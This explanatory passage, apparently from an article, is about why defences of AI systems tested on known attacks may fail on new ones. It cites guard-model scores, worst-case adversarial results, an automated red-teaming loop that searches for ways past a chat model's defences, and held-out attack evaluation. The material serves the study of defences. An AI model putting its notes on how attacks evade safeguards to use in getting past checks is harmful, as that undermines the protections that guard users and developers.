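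Extra training on known threats may even weaken a guard against new ones. In the fifth round, a corrective stage of reinforcement learning raised the scores on all five known threats by 1 to 5 points, but the score on mathematical symbols, which the guard had not yet encountered, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This single drop could be chance, but a developer who looked only at the five known threats would have missed it.

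Dai and colleagues trained their first two networks against a single attack, one with the penalty and one without. Against that attack, the network with the penalty scored 69.8% and the other scored 69.7%. Against the worst of all four attacks, they scored 31.3% and 1.2%. The test available before release did not reveal this difference. Adding an attack to a worst-case test can lower a fixed model's accuracy but never raise it, so a score on known attacks is at best an upper limit on the model's accuracy once new attacks are included.

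Developers can try to find new attacks before others do. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which one model searches for ways past a chat model's defences, and the chat model is then trained to refuse the attacks that worked. However, the attacking model starts from strategies in published research, so the attacks it finds may be similar to known ones.

Developers could also hold back one known attack type from training, test the system on it, and repeat this for each type. This would estimate how the system handles an attack it has not seen, provided that the new attack differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other, but someone designing an attack to get past the defence has an incentive to make it differ more.
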